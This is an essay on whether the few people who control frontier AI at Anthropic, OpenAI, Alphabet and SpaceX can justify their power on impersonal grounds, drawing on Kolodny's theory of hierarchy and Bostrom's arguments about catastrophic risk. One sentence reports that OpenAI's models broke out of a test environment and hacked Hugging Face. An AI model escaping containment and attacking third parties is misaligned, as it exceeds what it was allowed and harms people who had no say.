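# Impersonal justification for concentrated control of frontier AI

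## Who controls frontier AI and why that calls for a justification

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Building one takes specialised chips, data centres and scarce engineers on a scale that few companies can afford, and a small number of people inside each of those companies make the final decisions. They may be chief executives, directors or owners with a majority of the votes, or public officials where a government steps in. These people are the controllers of frontier AI. They decide how the systems work, who may use them and what dangers everyone else lives with.

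Defenders of this arrangement can argue that a dangerous technology is less likely to cause a disaster if fewer people control it, or that someone worse would take over if the present controllers gave it up. These reasons are impersonal because they do not rest on the interests or merits of whoever holds the power. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), a general theory of social hierarchy, the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny counts an "impersonal justification" among the things that can make unequal power less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. Whether the controllers of frontier AI have one depends on what power they hold and what is supposed to be wrong with their holding it.

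### Who has the last word

At Anthropic, control of the company is separate from ownership. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little voting power, because a single "Class F" share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. A private company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, lists them: Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president and chair of the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

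The Class F share pays nothing, and new stock cannot dilute it. The founders keep its voting power even if they give away 98% of their holdings, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses only once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

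The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said it wanted more than this because the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. As of late October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty.

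The four trustees pick the directors who supervise the executives, and they advise, but they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole filing and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), thought this could protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The public documents are vague about who would decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model, and Frazier could find no explicit rule sending that decision to the board.

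According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time. The Foundation owns about 26% of the business, Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The activist Catherine Bracy, a critic of the company, writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation's power comes from a special share, which would leave it in charge of the board even if it sold its entire stake.

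The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Delaware also secured a commitment that directors of the business "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security matters, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

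These are real powers on paper, but the people who hold them are mostly the same people they supervise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors who also sit on the board of the business. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. The chief executive, Sam Altman, is on both boards. He or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee gets involved only if it chooses to.

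Google's parent, Alphabet, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, have simpler control structures. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold stock with ten votes a share, and no trust or foundation has authority over them. Their stock gave them 52% of all votes at the time of PRI's undated shareholder proposal, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Both sit on the board with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and are employees with a salary of one dollar, according to Alphabet's (2026) proxy statement.

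SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Elon Musk held 85.1% of its votes before the offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX told investors that he would still control shareholder votes after the offering and elect a majority of the board. Axios also reported that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so Musk has some leverage over a rival developer.

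Other companies, including Meta and several Chinese developers, also build large models. But for these four companies alone, the founders, trustees and directors of Anthropic and OpenAI, plus Page, Brin, Pichai and Musk, total about thirty people.

The powers listed here are formal, and they can fail in practice. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had the right to do. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about safety, but whatever the cause, the staff and investors had more power at that moment than the board. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the present arrangements are sturdier. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies like these have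 to disclose so little that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed".

### Four powers

The control these people have covers at least four powers, and a reason that supports one of them may not support the others.

Controllers decide who gets access to a system. When Altman decides whether to release a new OpenAI model, he also decides whether anyone beyond the company's staff and chosen partners can use it.

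The companies that control frontier AI set its terms of use. Marcin Marciniak, in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), describes terms of service as a kind of private government, because a company can use them to decide what research and content to allow, or to suspend an account. According to the investor briefing *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Anthropic would not drop its limits on military uses of Claude in 2026, and the Defense Department responded with a "supply-chain" designation against the company, which a federal court ruled unlawful retaliation in August.

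The companies that control frontier AI expose other people to risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in deciding how OpenAI ran its tests.

They also steer what gets built next. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI ("closing the loop"), which the company told investors it must achieve or lose to its rivals.

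People can escape some of these powers more easily than others. A subscriber who dislikes one company's terms can often switch to another, though Marciniak warns that a business which has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one provider may find the move expensive. Switching providers doesn't protect anyone from the risk of a catastrophe. Someone who has never opened a chatbot is as exposed as the heaviest user, and Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People would also be unable to escape the effects of companies' choices about what to build next, if the systems turn out to matter as much as their makers expect.

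### What could be wrong with power that nobody abuses

Suppose all thirty or so people use these powers well. Prices are fair, the terms of use are sensible, no model escapes, and the next generation of systems cures diseases. Would anyone still have grounds to complain?

On Kolodny's theory, control of frontier AI may call for a justification. He argues from the case of the state, and Daniel Sharp sets out the steps in a review, *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2023). Political philosophers mostly work with two kinds of moral claim. Claims to improvement require others to make our situation better when doing so would not burden them too much. Rights against invasion require others to respect the boundaries of our persons, for instance by not assaulting us. Many people also believe that a state owes its subjects some special justification for ruling them. That belief survives even if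 the state makes everyone better off and shares out benefits and burdens fairly, so that nobody has a claim to improvement against it.

Kolodny argues that the complaint against such an ideal state is about its structure. The state has final and inescapable power over each of its subjects, and the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He doesn't think the complaint is about force, because most force by such a state would be justified defence of somebody's rights, and people would want a justification even from a state that used no force at all.

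He calls this remaining claim a *claim against inferiority*, meaning a person's moral claim not to stand beneath another natural person in a social hierarchy. He then applies the same kind of argument to other widespread convictions, for example that corruption and discrimination are wrong, and finds each time that the two familiar kinds of claim don't fully explain the conviction.

In this theory, a hierarchy consists of disparities in power, authority and regard. *Power* is roughly the capacity to make decisions that affect someone. *Authority* is roughly the capacity to give directions that others generally follow, as developers follow a company's usage policy. *Regard* is favourable treatment by others. Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, quotes Kolodny's gloss, "respect, courtesy, and a willingness to serve interests". An audience with the president, such as AI executives had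 at the White House on September 29, 2026, would be a case of regard. But regard counts against equality only where people have not merited it, and a president may have good reason to hear from people who know the technology.

Not every disparity in power is a wrong. A surgeon, for example, has power over a patient for an afternoon. Kolodny lists *tempering factors*, features of a relation that make a disparity count less or not at all, and impersonal justification is one of them. The objection is to untempered disparities, with bondage and caste as the extreme cases.

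Bondage and caste also illustrate a distinction that matters for AI. A slave has an identifiable master with greater power *over* him. A member of a low caste may have no master but still face a group of people who each have greater power *in comparison with* him, because they can do things to third parties, or get things from them, that he cannot. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, gives the example of a society in which drivers pick up white hitchhikers and pass black ones by. The white hitchhikers are better placed, even though none of them has any power over a black hitchhiker and refusing someone a lift hardly counts as interfering with them.

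Those who control frontier AI have direct power over others whenever they set terms or expose people to risk. Their decisions about access also give some people more power than others. If a company gives its strongest model to some firms or agencies and withholds it from others, those who have it can do things to the rest of the world that those without it cannot, even if no one interferes with anyone. A researcher outside the laboratories is in something like the hitchhiker's position if she cannot examine the systems her colleagues inside use daily. Whether that position amounts to inferiority depends on how long the gap lasts and what tempers it.

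Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be one another's superiors or inferiors, so Dario Amodei might be someone's superior but Anthropic cannot be. This is why the names above matter, and why saying that the decision belongs to a corporation, a trust or a foundation doesn't answer a complaint about unequal power. It also means that a justification would have to apply to the position rather than to the character of the person in it, since a kind master is still a superior.

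The objection that the theory fits states and not companies has some force. A company's power is not final, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI accept conditions, and paying customers can often escape it. But Wilson suggests that the factors which temper a state's hierarchy may also work in firms, so the framework can still apply to them. The complaint against a company's power looks weakest for the terms of use of a product with several good rivals, and strongest for exposure to risk and the direction of research, where nobody can opt out and few outsiders have any say.

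Complaints about inferiority are easily confused with two better-known complaints, about harm and about domination. A complaint about harm requires a loss or an invasion, and Hugging Face has one. A complaint about domination, the central idea of republican political philosophy, requires only that someone could interfere with my choices, whether or not they ever do. A start-up could make that complaint if its whole business depends on an account that Anthropic may suspend. Kolodny thinks republicans have mixed two worries, one about invasion and one about rank. Other people, alone or together, always have some capacity to interfere with us, so a complaint against the bare capacity may be impossible to satisfy. Republicans know this difficulty, as Wilson notes, and have tried to meet it. People can also have low rank without being exposed to interference. If the law announced harsher and more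 condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, and both deterred equally well, no one would be less safe or less free, but the law would still have marked black people as lesser. Someone who uses no AI and has suffered no loss from it may likewise object that a few people decide how much danger she lives with while she decides nothing for them.

### What Kolodny leaves unexplained

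Sharp admires Kolodny's book but finds a gap in its foundations. Claims to improvement rest on interests that everyone recognises, such as the interest in leading a flourishing life, but Kolodny does not say what interest claims against inferiority rest on. Sharp finds this asymmetry peculiar. He also sees having someone decide things for you and receiving less courtesy than your neighbour as rather different misfortunes, and asks why they should belong to a single category and why the same factors should answer both.

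Kolodny would probably reply that justification has to stop somewhere and that these claims are basic. His evidence for them is indirect. Without them, convictions about corruption, discrimination and the state that hardly anyone wants to give up would lose their support. Sharp grants that this argument is powerful, but he correctly observes that a reader who doubts the claims could instead become more sceptical of the convictions. He admits that he does not know what a deeper grounding would look like.

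Wilson's review contains a possible answer to Sharp, although he does not offer it as one. People are vulnerable to one another over long periods, so they need assurance that others will not try to subordinate them, and relations of equality provide it. This is a recognisable interest, and it fits AI rather well, since much of the public's unease is about what the controllers may do later. But it cannot be the full answer. As Wilson concedes, the assurance must be about something, and if it is about subordination, we have already assumed that subordination is bad. Wilson is less troubled than Sharp by the second worry, because he sees nothing wrong with a theory that recognises several kinds of inequality.

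The objection leaves the theory without a foundation but does not refute it. A reader may reasonably decide that hierarchy is bad only because of its effects, a position Sharp calls *instrumentalist*. These effects include oppression, lost freedom and damaged self-worth as well as physical harm. For such a reader, the fact that a few people stand above the rest is not an objection unless someone shows that the arrangement makes things go worse than they otherwise would.

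With frontier AI, much of that work is quickly done. A company that tells investors its industry may threaten humanity gives the instrumentalist a reason to ask why these people, under these checks, should be taking the risk. The instrumentalist will also ask whether the stated danger is real, whether a different arrangement would reduce it further, and whether the controllers are taking more power than the danger calls for, because a wrong answer to any of these has bad consequences. So either view requires most of the same examination.

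The two views disagree about power that nobody abuses. If there were solid evidence that a controller's decisions would turn out at least as well as anyone else's, with no loss of freedom or self-respect to anyone, the instrumentalist would need no further justification. On Kolodny's view, that evidence would not be enough, because other people would still be subject to the decisions of someone whose power over them might be untempered.

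## What makes a justification impersonal

Whether a controller's power is untempered depends on the rest of his relation to the people he affects. Kolodny's *primary* tempering factors reduce an inequality. Power counts for less if it arises only in a chance encounter, if it covers only a few places or kinds of decision, or if people can easily escape it. Wilson notes that it also counts for less between people who are equals in some other recognised relationship. A manager and a clerk who have equal votes in the same elections might be an example.

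Some power would be useless if it were brief, narrow or easy to escape. A judge, for example, could not settle a dispute if the losing side could walk away. Kolodny has said that one of the first questions of politics is whether a large society that needs concentrated power can reconcile it with equal standing. As Sharp explains, he therefore adds a *secondary* list of factors for inequalities that people cannot or should not limit enough through the primary factors. This list is meant for offices. In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, a dissertation that criticises Kolodny from an anarchist standpoint, Valliere (2025) describes an office in this theory as a stable position from which one person makes decisions that affect others, through certain procedures. A chief executive who makes the final decision on releasing a model holds such an office, and the primary factors do little to reduce his power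 to expose strangers to a catastrophe.

The secondary factors are impersonal justification and seven others. Least discretion means that officials use no more power than the reasons for their office require. Equal application means that officials are bound by their own decisions. Downward accountability means that officials answer to the people under them, and upward un-accountability means that those people do not answer to the officials. Equal influence means that everyone under the power has the same opportunity to affect its use, and equal consideration means that the institution treats them all equally. Equal citizenship is a stronger combination of equal influence and equal consideration.

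Defenders of concentrated control over AI need an impersonal justification before anything else on this list, because without a reason for the control, nobody can tell whether an official has taken more power than that reason requires.

### Reasons anyone would have

Kolodny starts from the fact that if another person makes decisions that affect you, no arrangement can stop you from being subject to that person. But your situation can come close to what it would be if you were not. In the reply to critics that contains his hitchhiker example, Kolodny calls power of this kind "depersonalized". The holder has it for reasons that are no more his than yours, and he adds as little of himself as possible when he uses it. The complaint against the power weakens as your situation gets closer to not being subject to another person.

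Impersonal reasons, on his account, have no basis in the interests, projects or relationships of the person who holds the power. They are reasons that any agent would have. Valliere finds three kinds in *The Pecking Order*:

- The office improves everyone's situation as far as it can while being fair to each person.
- The office prevents people from violating one another's rights.
- The office prevents people from becoming one another's inferiors in some other part of life.

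These match the three kinds of moral claim in Kolodny's theory: claims to improvement, rights against invasion and claims against inferiority. If those are what people may demand of one another, anyone has a reason to support an office that helps secure them.

The words about fairness matter because they show that Kolodny means the choices open to each person, not a total that someone could raise by sacrificing a few people. Suppose a company withheld a medical model from hospitals in poor countries because doing so made everyone else very slightly safer. The total might go up, but the hospitals' patients could still object that the company had unfairly traded away their chances.

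The catastrophe argument appeals both to improving everyone's situation and to preventing rights violations. If wide access to a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, restricting access would leave nearly everyone better off and stop the terrorist from violating his victims' rights. If the feared disaster is an accident, such as a system escaping its makers' control, the argument appeals mainly to improving everyone's situation, although reckless developers arguably also violate the rights of the people they endanger.

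People who make the worse-concentration argument appeal mainly to preventing inferiority elsewhere. They accept one hierarchy because they expect the alternative to be a harsher one, under a dictator or a less scrupulous company, for example. Kolodny does not mention this kind of reason in his 2025 reply. His only two examples there are the public interest and respect for "deontological constraints" (moral limits on what anyone may do to a person, however good the results). But he warns that he is simplifying, and it would be strange if a theory built on claims against inferiority gave nobody a reason to prevent it.

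So both arguments offer the right kind of reason, but a reason of the right kind can still be false.

A justification can also be impersonal for some people and not for others. *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (Bistagnino 2025) reports the distinction Kolodny draws in the book between globally and locally impersonal reasons. Promoting the public good is a global reason, which everybody has. A local reason is shared equally by the people on both sides of a particular inequality, as compatriots share duties of mutual aid. A common defence of the American companies is that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals. An American executive and an American citizen might share that reason. A Brazilian has no such tie to the United States, but a catastrophe would affect her too. To justify the executive's power over her, someone would have to show that an American lead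 makes the world safer or prevents a worse hierarchy.

### Why a tie is not enough

An office needs more than an acceptable reason. Kolodny requires that its power serve impersonal reasons "at least as well as any alternative", and that it also serve them "better than any alternative not marked by a similar asymmetry". This is the comparative condition. Write *S(x)* for how well an arrangement *x* serves the impersonal reasons. An office *o* meets the condition only if:

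- *S(o)* ≥ *S(a)* for every alternative *a*, and
- *S(o)* > *S(e)* for every alternative *e* that lacks a similar inequality.

Suppose a company's chief executive alone decides which models to release, and he would stop nine in ten dangerous releases. If another candidate for his job would also decide alone and stop nine in ten, the tie doesn't count against the executive, because replacing him would leave everyone's standing unchanged. But if the other candidate would stop all ten, the executive fails the condition, because an alternative serves the reason better.

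Suppose that a panel elected by the people at risk could make the same decisions as the executive, who stops nine dangerous releases in ten. If the panel would stop only eight, his power can still be justified. If the panel would also stop nine, it can't, because the inequality benefits no one and so nothing outweighs the complaint of those under him. Only an instrumentalist would be indifferent between the executive and an equally effective panel.

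The panel is also unequal, since its members have more power than the voters. But the condition mentions only a *similar* inequality, so the natural reading is that a clearly less unequal arrangement can defeat the justification for the office, even if it still involves some hierarchy. Kolodny gives no measure of similarity, and people will disagree about close cases.

A justification can meet the condition without identifying a single rightful holder of the power. Two candidates for an office, or two ways of filling it, can be equally good. If a company proved that someone must restrict access to a dangerous model, it would not have shown that its own chief executive must be the one to do it.

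The condition also has no minimum margin, which is odd. An executive who stops nine dangerous releases in ten does better than a panel that stops slightly fewer, but a reader might reasonably doubt that such a small gain can justify such a large difference in power. Kolodny has a partial answer, because he now thinks that very great power needs more than an impersonal justification. Below that level, a small advantage can still justify a considerable inequality under his wording.

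The comparison also depends on the surrounding institutions. Kolodny writes of serving impersonal reasons "against the relevant background", and Bistagnino's summary covers both the existence of an office and its operation. An executive's power over releases might be impersonally justified in a country with no competent regulator, but not once the country has one. Even if the background stays the same, the power might lose its justification if the office has a good reason to exist but its occupant runs it badly.

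Valliere calls the comparative condition "fairly explosive", and he is right that it puts the burden of proof on those who defend an unequal office. They have to show that every less unequal arrangement would do worse. Valliere complains that Kolodny himself assumes this without argument when he discusses the state and the firm.

### Sorting the reasons people give

Preventing a pandemic is an impersonal reason for restricting access to a model. It would be a reason for anyone, including the people who lose access, and it would stay the same if someone else controlled the model.

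"We built it" is personal as it stands, since it refers to the speaker's own project. But it might be short for the claim that few people would develop useful systems if they expected to lose control of them afterwards. That argument is about everyone's situation, but it meets the comparative condition only if patents, prizes or a generous payment would not work as well. The builders might instead mean that taking the system away would violate their property rights. Any agent has a reason to respect rights, so this cannot be dismissed as mere self-interest. But ownership usually protects a thing against theft and does not settle what the owner may do to others with it. Owning a model gives nobody a right to decide how much danger strangers should live with, just as owning a chemical works gives nobody a right to poison the river.

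"Investors need a return" is a personal reason in most uses. On Bistagnino's summary, an impersonal reason cannot depend on the interests of *any* particular individual, which rules out the investors' interests. Kolodny's 2025 wording mentions only the interests of the person who wields the power, but a chief executive still can't make the reason impersonal by saying he is thinking of other people's savings. The public interest includes investors' interests but gives them no priority over everyone else's. The reason becomes mixed if the argument is that a company needs profits to pay for safety research. The safety research is then the impersonal part, and the returns count only if they are the best way to pay for it. The commitment that Delaware secured from OpenAI in effect removes the personal part of this reason from safety decisions.

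The claim "We are the most careful" is much harder to classify as personal or impersonal, because it is partly about the speaker and partly about how likely a disaster is.

### Competence and virtue

Kolodny's definition rules out reasons based on the holder's interests, projects and relationships, but not reasons based on skill. A hospital's reason for letting a trained surgeon operate rather than a porter is impersonal, even though it depends on what the surgeon can do.

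A controller who cites his own carefulness may be giving a personal or an impersonal reason. He may mean that his good character entitles him to power, as a reward or as something natural to a person like him. That is a personal reason, and a kind master could give it too. Or he may mean that careful people make disasters less likely and that he is careful. That reason is impersonal because it rests on preventing disasters, and his carefulness is only a means to that.

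One way to tell whether a justification is impersonal is to imagine replacing the controller. The justification belongs to the office if it would be just as good for an equally careful successor, but it is probably personal if it would disappear with the current controller. A controller who sincerely justifies his control by his competence should therefore accept that others can test that competence, and that he should leave if a better candidate appears.

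Some arrangements at AI companies are hard to justify impersonally. Defenders of the Class F share would need to explain why preventing a catastrophe requires Anthropic's seven founders in particular, when others might be just as careful. A seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is easier to defend because it is an office that a successor can fill.

Appeals to virtue are weaker than appeals to skill. Examiners can test whether a surgeon knows anatomy, but they have no good test for restraint. Power may also change the people who have it. Valliere argues that we cannot cleanly separate an office from its occupant, because years of doing a job shape a person's habits inside and outside it. If so, a founder's carefulness before he had much power is only limited evidence of how he will use it now.

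The political version of this problem is "epistocracy," which Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* defines as rule by those who know best. Viehoff observes that most of us reject the idea that superior knowledge gives anyone a right to political authority. A theory of hierarchy does not by itself explain why we are right to reject it. Estlund, a theorist of democracy, argues that accounts built on a claim against being ruled by others must still address the argument from knowledge. Bistagnino presses Kolodny on whether experts would have an impersonal justification for ruling everyone else if they could demonstrably govern more justly and serve the public better than elected officials.

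Kolodny conceded that his book was unclear on this point, and he now describes two thresholds. The primary factors determine how great a power is. Once it passes a lower threshold, people have a complaint against it unless it meets the conditions of impersonal justification and least discretion. Past a higher threshold, the people under the power must also have equal influence over it. In Kolodny's view, flight attendants and professors pass only the lower threshold. As long as they use their power for the right reasons, their passengers and students have no complaint, though a professor who sold grades would give his students one. At least the highest offices of the state pass the higher threshold, so if experts ran a country without elections, their subjects would have a complaint however well the experts governed.

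This answer seems right, but it depends heavily on thresholds that Kolodny does not specify. A chatbot's terms of use may not reach even the lower threshold if customers have good alternatives. Power to expose everyone on earth to a catastrophe looks much more like a head of government's power than a professor's. A government that can overrule a company reduces the company's power only to the extent that it would actually do so. If controllers pass the higher threshold, being the most careful people available cannot be enough to justify their control.

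### A harbour pilot

A case without AI is easier to judge. Suppose a port requires every large ship to let a local pilot direct it through a narrow channel. The captain keeps formal command but nearly always does what the pilot says.

The pilot has power over the captain and crew, and over the people along the shore, whose fishing a grounded tanker would ruin. The primary factors already reduce this power a good deal, since a passage takes two hours and the pilot directs only navigation. But a captain with business in the port has to accept a pilot on every visit, so some power remains for the port to justify.

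The port's reason is that pilots prevent groundings, which benefits everyone on the ship or the shore and protects them from reckless captains. The pilots would be giving personal reasons if they defended the rule by saying that they need the work or that their fathers did the same job. A pilot's knowledge of the sandbanks is not a personal reason, because the port tests it in an examination and anyone else who passes may take her place. Her skill therefore helps justify the office without giving her a personal claim to it.

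The next step is to compare compulsory pilotage with the alternatives. The port could employ the pilots itself or license a private association of them. Suppose either system would lead to one grounding in every ten thousand passages. This tie doesn't undermine the case for compulsory pilotage, because captains would be under a pilot's direction either way. The relevant alternative is to let captains steer their own ships with electronic charts, which would remove this inequality altogether. If captains on their own would run aground five times in ten thousand passages, compulsory pilotage is still justified by this comparison. But if better charts and sensors brought that figure down to one, the port would lose its justification for forcing captains to take pilots, even if the pilots were as good as before. It could still offer a pilot to any captain who wanted one.

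A pilot whose power is justified must also keep to her job. She may set a ship's course and speed, but she may not tell the captain which tug company to hire. If she cites fog to delay one company's ships while sending others through the same fog, the fog doesn't explain the delay. Her power is on the scale of a flight attendant's, so an impersonal justification is enough if she stays within its limits, and captains don't need an equal say in how the port uses that power.

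Much of this is easy because ports can count how often ships run aground. Nobody has a comparable record of the worst AI disasters, so the people judging a controller will often have to rely on forecasts, including some made by the controller.

### The questions to ask

Once someone has identified a particular power and the people who hold it, the standard becomes a series of questions:

1. If the reason is a catastrophe, would having fewer controllers really make that catastrophe less likely?
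2. If the reason is that someone worse would take over, would that person really get the power, and would the resulting hierarchy be worse?
3. Would any arrangement that concentrates power less serve the reason at least as well?
4. Do the holders have and use only as much power as the reason requires?
5. Does the stated reason explain what they do, or is it a pretext?
6. When the answers are put together for an actual decision, is this particular power justified?
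7. Is the power so great that even an impersonal justification leaves people with a complaint unless they have an equal say in it?

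## Testing the claim that fewer controllers prevent catastrophe

Anyone would have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, so preventing one can help justify the power of the people who control frontier AI, but only if a catastrophe is less likely when fewer people have that power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning for thinking that it is, although he was writing about technology in general and not defending any company.

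### Easy nuclear weapons

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, since scientists in other countries would have discovered it independently, and they could not have rid the world of glass and metal. Most people would never have built a bomb, but a few would have, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and they would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom calls the people who would do this even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belongs to this group, then a hundred million people who can make the bomb include about a hundred who would use it.

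An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has had one. Bostrom attributes this to luck. He hypothesises that if technology continues to develop, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at stopping individuals and the world becomes much better at making states cooperate. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

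Frontier AI might create this kind of danger by giving an ordinary person expert help with a biological weapon. It might also cause a disaster that nobody intended. Bostrom's example of a nasty surprise is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which was two and a half times as powerful as scientists had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. From here, a defender of concentrated control can argue as follows:

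1. Some frontier AI systems will be able to cause a catastrophe, either in the wrong hands or by accident.
2. The more people can run such a system without anyone else's safeguards, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it or misjudge it.
3. The companies that build these systems can keep them scarce for long enough to matter.
4. Keeping them scarce hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders.
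5. The few people who keep control will not cause the catastrophe themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any similar harm. His doubt is weaker now for hacking, which AI has made much easier. It is harder to dismiss for pandemics, but waiting for a trend would be unwise because the first data point could be a pandemic. Hanson also worried that people who reason from extreme cases make bad policy. That worry is reasonable, because almost any amount of power can look justified if the imagined disaster is large enough.

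Bostrom suggests having DNA made to order by a "small number of closely monitored providers" instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. This is the closest he comes to proposing that a few companies control a dangerous technology, and he does not conclude that they should run it as they see fit. An AI company that keeps a model on its own computers and sells access to it works in much the same way as these DNA providers, but it may not be closely monitored.

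He also argues that mild restrictions may not reduce the risk much. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use a catastrophic technology might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance whether a catastrophe would take hundreds of such people or just one. So a defender of restriction has to show that it keeps a dangerous system away from nearly everyone.

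### Mistakes by well-meaning people

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later ruined large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the one most optimistic about it decides for all of them, even if nobody is selfish or reckless. This is a good impersonal reason for restriction because it doesn't depend on thinking worse of the people who lose access than of those who keep it.

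Suppose that *n* developers each have a system that would be disastrous to release, and that each has the same chance *p* of mistakenly releasing it. One developer avoids the mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If the developers judge independently, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the chance of a mistaken release is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

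In the version by Bostrom and colleagues, each person estimates the value of the step with some random error, so *p* depends on how bad the step is compared with the size of the errors. Suppose the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If the step is one unit worse than doing nothing, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it a good idea, and the chance that at least one of four people makes this mistake is about 50%. If the step is three units worse, each person's chance is only about 0.1%, and even with twenty people the chance of a mistake is less than 3%. The curse is therefore weak when a step is plainly disastrous. A defender of restriction who applies it to AI catastrophes needs the additional, plausible claim that developers' uncertainty about their systems is large even compared with the harm at stake.

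History seems to count against the argument. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not have been better off if people had always deferred to one another in this way, since dissidents and mavericks often made progress that their contemporaries would have stopped. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some extra boldness.

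The historical objection is weak for catastrophes, because no historical record could include a mistake that ended civilisation. But it is a good objection to applying the unilateralist's curse to everything that happens at an AI company, because a general rule against acting alone would also stop an employee from revealing that her employer has hidden a danger.

The formula counts parties who can act alone, not everyone who has a say, and this is a more serious problem for the controllers. The thirty or so people at the top of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and SpaceX make at most four independent release decisions if each company decides as a body. So the formula gives no reason to prefer a chief executive to a board, or a board to a much larger assembly. Voting can even make mistakes rarer. If three people each have an independent 5% chance of error and decide by majority, the chance of a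 mistaken release is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for one person alone. Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority votes for this reason. Their other recommendations include having each person who can act alone demand stronger evidence when more people are in the same position.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" also discusses who should vote. People who thought a project too dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means leans towards optimism. This applies to frontier AI, where anyone who declined to build it because it seemed too dangerous now has no part in deciding whether to release it. The paper suggests that it may be morally better to include everyone the decision affects. The curse is therefore a reason to prevent developers from acting alone, but not a reason to leave the decision to developers as a group.

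### Few controllers or one

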